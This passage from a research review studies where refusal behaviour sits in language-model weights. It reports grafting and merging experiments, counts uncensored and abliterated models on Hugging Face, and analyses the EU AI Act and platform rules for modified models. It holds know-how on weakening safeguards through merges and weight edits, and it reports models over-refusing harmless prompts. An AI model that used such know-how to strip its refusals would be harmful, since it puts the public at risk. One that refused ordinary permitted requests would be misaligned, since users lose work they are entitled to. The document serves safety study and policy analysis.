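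In every comparison, grafting the MLPs transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as grafting the attention weights. This may be partly because the MLPs are larger. Calculated from the models' dimensions, they have about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. On TwinPrompt, the Llama MLPs transferred 4.2 times as many refusals with 4.2 times as many weights. The results support the conclusion that most of the transferable refusal is in the MLPs, but they do not show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

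The Llama donor had refused all 30 SGXSTest prompts during selection, but grafting only its MLPs produced 4 refusals, and grafting only its attention weights produced none. Most of the donor's refusals on these prompts must therefore depend on attention and MLPs working together, or on the few remaining weights.

### Layers 8 to 11, and why refusals don't add up

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They added the donor's blocks to the recipient one at a time, each time choosing the block that gave the most refusals. They chose the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and prompt set.

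This agreement is weaker than it sounds. On SGXSTest, the block tied with four others in the Qwen pair, at three refusals each, and with all the others in the Llama pair, at zero. A tie-break rule that counted safe answers other than explicit refusals settled both choices. In the Llama pair, the block ranked first on AdvBench with a single refusal. It again ranked first in the check with 100 prompts, but with 13 refusals against 11 for the runner-up. The block contains a seventh of the Qwen pair's MLP weights, so 13 refusals on 100 prompts are little evidence that refusal behavior is strongly concentrated there.

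The next table shows the number of refusals out of 30 as the researchers added more blocks.

| Blocks transplanted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| Qwen pair, SGXSTest | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Qwen pair, AdvBench | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
| Llama pair, TwinPrompt | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
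| Llama pair, SGXSTest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama pair, AdvBench | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

In five of the six searches, adding another safety-tuned block lowered the number of refusals at least once. The largest drop was from 24 to 19. With 100 prompts, adding the last block lowered the number from 64 to 61.

Many of these drops could be chance, because the models generated their replies with some randomness. Zong and colleagues tested each order of adding blocks on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke over-refusal. Every order produces the same model once all seven blocks of the Qwen pair are in place, but that model refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts in the three runs, so a drop of one or two refusals is weak evidence of an effect.

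The large increases are better evidence that the blocks depend on one another. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks brought three refusals in total on TwinPrompt when tested separately and 21 when combined. The last block added brought none by itself but raised the count from 12 to 21. A threshold like the one that may operate in weight merges could produce this pattern, with most single blocks changing nothing and the last one turning many replies into refusals at once. A threshold alone can't explain real drops, which would require some blocks to interfere with others.

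### Over-refusal travels too

The Qwen donor's MLPs also made the recipient refuse some harmless requests. On TwinPrompt's harmless prompts, the recipient with all of the donor's MLPs refused 11 of 30, while the one with the donor's attention weights refused none. With 100 prompts, the two models refused 33 and 2, respectively.

Zong and colleagues selected these prompts the same way, keeping harmless requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered. The 11 refusals therefore mean that the transplant carried over about a third of the donor's mistaken refusals, not that the model would refuse a third of ordinary requests. The transplant carried over nearly two thirds of the donor's correct refusals on the same benchmark, so it was somewhat selective.

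The Llama pair showed no over-refusal on TwinPrompt, but only five prompts had passed the selection. The model with the full MLP transplant refused 3 of 18 harmless prompts from SGXSTest.

### What this means for a model assembled from parts

A recipient with the donor's attention weights is nearly the same as a donor with the recipient's MLPs. In the Qwen pair, such a recipient kept only 5, 2 and 10 of 30 refusals. This matters for a mixture of experts like Beyonder, which takes its attention weights from one model and its MLPs from several. Choosing a base model that refuses well may not be enough if the experts refuse badly. Conversely, an expert that refuses too much may make the merged model do the same whenever the router selects it.

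As with weight merges, the share of safety-tuned weights in a graft poorly predicts refusals. *GrugCap 27B*, a community graft, takes layers 10 to 44 from one fine-tune and the other 29 layers, along with the vision module, from another. Its maker calculates that 47.9 percent of the weights come from the first model and calls the boundaries "a heuristic choice". The Llama pair shows why such a percentage is of little use for predicting refusals, since grafting either half of the donor's layers would give a similar figure.

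It is unclear how far these lessons extend. The study covers only two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger check repeated only the Qwen pair. Its prompts came from cases where donor and recipient disagreed, which makes differences easy to see but provides little evidence about everyday requests. The general warning against adding up the effects of separate parts is better supported than the exact location, because large interactions appeared in both families.

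### Other evidence on where refusal sits

Other researchers also find that a small part of the network strongly affects refusal, but they disagree about how small. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons (the individual units inside a layer) from a safety-trained model into an earlier version of it recovered over 90 percent of the trained model's safety performance. These were 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the neurons, depending on the model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarises later work as placing safety in less than 1 percent of the parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that an average of 88 neurons in the vision models they studied, under 0.01 percent, measurably affected refusals of harmful text. They found at most nine such neurons for harmful pictures, which suggests that refusals of pictures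 depend on many small contributions.

These percentages measure different things. Removing a few neurons can weaken refusal even if those neurons are not enough to produce it. The transplants tested whether a part is enough to make another model refuse, and often even all the MLPs together were not.

The depth also varies. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) found that safe and unsafe examples were easiest to tell apart in layers 15 to 23 of a 26-layer model, much deeper than layers 8 to 11 of a model with 28 or 32. Both results could be right, because the effects of earlier layers may become easy to detect only in later ones. The same study used information from selected layers to guide safety training. Using four layers gave 96.8 percent safe replies and using all 26 gave 92.4 percent, so including more layers again did not help.

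In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) doubt that any part of the weights is specific to safety. They identified the main directions in which alignment training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models further and kept only the new changes along those directions. Compared with keeping an equal amount of the change along random directions, this made both maths training and training on harmful answers more effective. When they instead trained on a mix of maths and harmful examples and removed the changes along those directions, maths ability and harmfulness fell together.

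This does not contradict the transplant results, because a part can be important both for refusal and for much else. A graft chosen for its effect on refusals will therefore probably change other abilities too. Zong and colleagues tested their hybrids only on refusals, so the effect of the transplants on maths, programming or general knowledge is unknown.

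## Uncensored derivatives on Hugging Face and who answers for them

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored derivatives, which are models whose refusals someone has deliberately reduced, whereas merging or grafting usually changes refusals by accident. Other people then use some of these uncensored models in their own merges.

### Three counts of uncensored models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for repositories (each one model's page and files) with terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "unlock" in their names, tags or descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories of text-generating models from 1,303 accounts, about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on the site. Together they had about 43 million downloads, not much more than the 38 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

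The keyword search misses any uncensored model whose maker didn't advertise the change. It also matches storytelling models that nobody has uncensored, because one of the keywords was "roleplay".

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models that aren't advertised as such. They built a graph showing which models and datasets came from which others, labelled a small part of it, and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels. They identified 11,598 uncensored models in this graph of 17,104. All 84 they picked at random and tested were uncensored, so the false alarm rate is probably below 4 percent. But their definition covers any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is the ordinary Mistral 7B base model.

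The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' 2026 paper. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* combined keyword searches with a crawl of known producers' accounts and used GPT-5 to sort the results, but did not check the sorting against human judgement.

| Study | Method | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | keywords, to September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | repackaged copies, some role-play models |
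| Lin and colleagues | ancestry | 11,598 models | base models without safety tuning |
| 10a Labs | keywords and accounts, January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 repositories | 8,164 repackaged copies, 178 datasets |

The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The best figure for the number of distinct uncensored models is the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted separately from copies and merges.

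### How often they comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The September 2025 preprint reports that the modified models complied with 74.1 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8 percent. The journal version, published a month later, reports 80.0 and 19.2 percent. It used GPT-5 to classify whether each reply complied, and those classifications matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 percent of 300 cases.

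The average doesn't necessarily hold for all 8,608 repositories, because the selection favoured the largest recent model in each family that could still run on a local machine. The unmodified models also aren't matched parents of the modified ones, and one of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39 percent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. Only about 3 percent of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so these had little effect on the result. The test had no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the modified models were less likely to refuse them.

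### Makers, repackagers and copies

A few accounts handle most of the traffic. Sokhansanj found that the top five served 60.6 percent of all downloads and the top 20 served 85.8 percent. (The paper's abstract has "top 5%" instead of the top five. That would be 65 accounts, whose share can't be smaller than that of the top 20.)

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers of these models, 61 percent of whom had published just one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, mainly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers, but only 24 percent of makers did this. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged copies. The largest has a public request system and converts models semi-automatically.

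Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800, or more than nine each. The rest averaged about two. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place, because they belong to other accounts and may be on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to five other platforms. No website can delete the copies on people's own computers.

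The account Triangle104, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that these models are still available elsewhere, but does not say how many remain or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Counting how many of the 936 were still available a month later would have been a good test of how well copies survive a removal.

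The number of people who use the compressed copies is also unclear. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 percent of downloads to compressed models, but this must be too low, because the largest repackaging account alone had 21.5 percent of all downloads. The method treated a model as uncompressed unless its labels showed otherwise, so it probably missed many copies.

### Growth and known uses

According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 new originals a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. An automated tool released that autumn explains much of the increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. That leaves about 155 a month with no sign of the tool, which is still well above the earlier rate. Huo Jingnan of NPR reported in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with directly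 edited weights by May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

Because more uploads do not necessarily mean more use, 10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that use or recommend an uncensored model, and found 1,643. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs attributes it to Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run.

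GPT-5 classified a quarter of these programs as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or for writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous, so the published results have no category for harmless programs. Most of the programs probably have few users, since they average only seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes).

Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 used uncensored models, for purposes that included erotic role-play and writing malicious code. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Evidence about individual users is mostly anecdotal, because the models run offline, where nobody can monitor them. WYSU cites someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. The claim shows intent, but not whether the model gave a useful answer.

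### Merges, layer edits and deliberate changes

Most uncensored models come from deliberate fine-tuning or from direct weight editing, which hobbyists call abliteration. 10a Labs classified 547 repositories as merges, or 4.4 percent of the total. This understates their share, because two thirds of the repositories are repackaged copies, some of them presumably copies of merges. Leaving the copies out gives

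```
merges / (merges + originals)  =  547 / (547 + 3471)  ≈  13.6%
```

or roughly one model in seven. Even this is uncertain, since 21 percent of the originals carry no information about how they were made.

Nobody has counted layer edits separately. Among the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested, two Qwen derivatives have 42 and 37 billion parameters, while the models they appear to come from have 30 and 32 billion, respectively. Their makers probably added layers, but both models' names also indicate a direct edit to the refusals, so the added layers may not have contributed to their compliance.

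These counts cover models that people describe as uncensored and their descendants. They mostly leave out merges that lost refusal behavior by accident. Finding those would require testing ordinary merges with harmful and harmless prompts.

### Refusals lost several generations back

Suppose U is an uncensored fine-tune of a chat model, and C and D are ordinary fine-tunes of the same chat model. One hobbyist averages U with C, another averages U with D, and a third averages the two results:

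```
M1  =  ½ · U   +  ½ · C
M2  =  ½ · U   +  ½ · D
M3  =  ½ · M1  +  ½ · M2   =   ½ · U  +  ¼ · C  +  ¼ · D
```

Half of M3 comes from U, although U is not one of its direct parents. If uncensoring changed a weight by u, M3 keeps ½u, as much as M1 does. Averaging M3 with a model unrelated to U would reduce this to ¼u. Stacking does not dilute the change. If a frankenmerge takes ten layers from U and someone later copies them into another stack, those layers still carry the full change.

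The merge file for M3 lists only M1 and M2. To find out about U, a reader has to open both parents' pages, which Hugging Face calls model cards, and check what they were made from. This works if every maker filled in the card and nobody has since deleted a parent, but cards are often incomplete. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose card does not indicate whether it has safeguards but lists a training dataset known to contain harmful content. 10a Labs could not identify the original model behind 6.3 percent of its repositories, most of them copies of models with invented names.

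Knowing a merge's parents isn't enough to tell how it will behave. The Gemma merge kept refusing even though one of its parents almost never refused. Conversely, the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests is a merge that complied more often than its uncensored parent. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make a model less safe, but the merge's other parents may have been even more compliant.

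A useful model card for a merge would list all its known ancestors and identify any that were deliberately modified to refuse less. It would also include the merge's own rates of refusal, over-refusal and harmful compliance, since these can't be predicted from the list of ancestors.

### How much risk do these models add?

One concern is that these models remove an obstacle permanently. A person who tricks a commercial chatbot into answering may find the trick blocked the next day, and the company may see the conversation. Neither risk applies to an uncensored model on a private computer. In a demonstration, some edited models responded cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told WYSU that the encouragement worried him more than the information. He feared its effect on someone with no other social contact,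 a concern that applies even if every fact in the answer is already public.

The case against uncensored derivatives rests on what the models can already do, since removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares original Llama 3 models with versions whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Those scores rose with model size, from about 55 percent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent at 405 billion.

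Sokhansanj found that modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as ones with 70 billion, though the smaller models' answers were probably worse. The most common size in that dataset was about 8 billion parameters, and 41 percent of the models that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion. For tasks that need expert knowledge, models this small probably add little to what a determined person could find with a search engine. The argument is weaker for scam messages or harassment, where average writing is good enough and the model mainly adds volume.

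It also gets weaker over time. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an uncensored derivative may be able to do next year what only a large company's model can do today.

### Why people want them

Many people use uncensored models for ordinary reasons. Fiction writers, for example, want violence or sex in their stories. Of the programs that 10a Labs found, 37 percent were general-purpose chatbots, the largest group, and 92 were for role-play and storytelling. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told WYSU that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter added that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

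Complaints about over-refusal have some basis. In the pruning study by Dhoka and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B refused half of the harmless prompts. Someone who keeps running into such refusals may well download a version that refuses nothing, although a model that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more accurately would serve them just as well. Sokhansanj suggests letting people adjust a model to their own values, so that fewer feel they need a fully uncensored one.

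Others object on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told WYSU that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Nobody has surveyed users to find out how common each reason is.

### When does a modifier become the provider?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. The Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives two dates in 2026 but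 describes the same compute threshold as the 2025 text.

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's (2025) indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

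Averaging, stacking, deleting or repeating layers involves no training, so its training compute is zero and falls below any threshold. Even the search for a good edit would hardly matter if it counted as training. Suppose two gaming cards each perform 10^14 operations per second for ten days:

```
search        2 × 10^14 × 864,000 seconds   ≈  1.7 × 10^20
threshold     10^23 / 3                     ≈  3.3 × 10^22
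```

The search uses about a two-hundredth of the lower fixed threshold. Healing can cross it only in a very long run. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a stack the size of SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, would need about 520 billion tokens to reach the threshold.

The compute criterion is a poor fit for these edits. The Commission chose it because it expects a modification using this much compute to change a model significantly, and because modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". But merges and weight edits can change a model's behavior a great deal without any training.

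The broader test might still apply to untrained edits. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. Read literally, that excludes every untrained edit. But the Commission calls the threshold indicative in its guidelines, and the FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Someone could argue that removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk significantly changes that risk. That argument would be much harder to make for an 8-billion-parameter model, the size most hobbyists edit.

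Two further points make it unlikely that a hobbyist would face serious obligations:

- The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A free upload by a private person may not qualify, while a company that commissions an uncensored model and sells access to it almost certainly does.
- A modifier's duties extend only to the modification. Models under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. What remains is a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and an untrained merge has no new training data to describe.

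The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but a typical hobbyist merge probably has no provider to fine. The original developer answers for the model it released, and the person who made the merge falls below the threshold for counting as a provider.

Mayer Brown reports that a 2026 amendment to EU law bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans placing a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty depends on what the system can produce, regardless of how much computation went into modifying it. But the ban applies only to images, video and audio, so it doesn't cover merged text models.

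### Licences and Hugging Face's rules

A developer can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, but can't see what people run on their own computers. Lin and colleagues traced the web applications in their study to 98 open-source uncensored models and found that at least 25 of the models (25.5 percent) were being used in breach of their licences. The researchers could detect the breaches because the applications were public. For some merges, it isn't clear what the licence permits. One example is miquliz-120b, which contains a leaked model that has no licence.

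Hugging Face is better placed to act, because it hosts the files. Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models violates its content policy, and that the company intervenes only when users report a model. Yet thousands of models openly labelled as weight-edited were on the site in May 2026. Either Hugging Face interprets its policy more narrowly than they do, or it rarely enforces it. Triangle104's disappearance might be a case of enforcement, but the cause is unknown.

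The platform could pressure the few accounts that do most of the repackaging, which 10a Labs calls the narrowest point in the supply. Removing three accounts would affect far more copies than removing three makers. But repackaging is largely automated and takes no rare skill, so others could probably take over. Weidmann told WYSU that work was already under way to keep the refusal-removing tool available if platforms ban the resulting models.

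### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If neither the law nor the platform reliably covers modified models, developers could try to build safeguards that are harder to remove. One approach is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge or to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They found better evidence for removing harmful topics from the text before pretraining. Overall, they call the methods for protecting open-weight models immature.

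Filtering has a particular advantage against layer edits, because repeating, deleting or reordering layers can weaken a refusal but can't supply knowledge that none of the layers contain. Merging could restore some of the missing knowledge, for example by averaging a filtered model with an unfiltered relative. The tests that Bengio and colleagues cite for unlearning concern fine-tuning, not merging.

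Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm, and it appears to prevent complex tasks, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text. A developer cannot filter out everything that might help an attacker, because the programming skill a model needs to write software is also useful for breaking into it.
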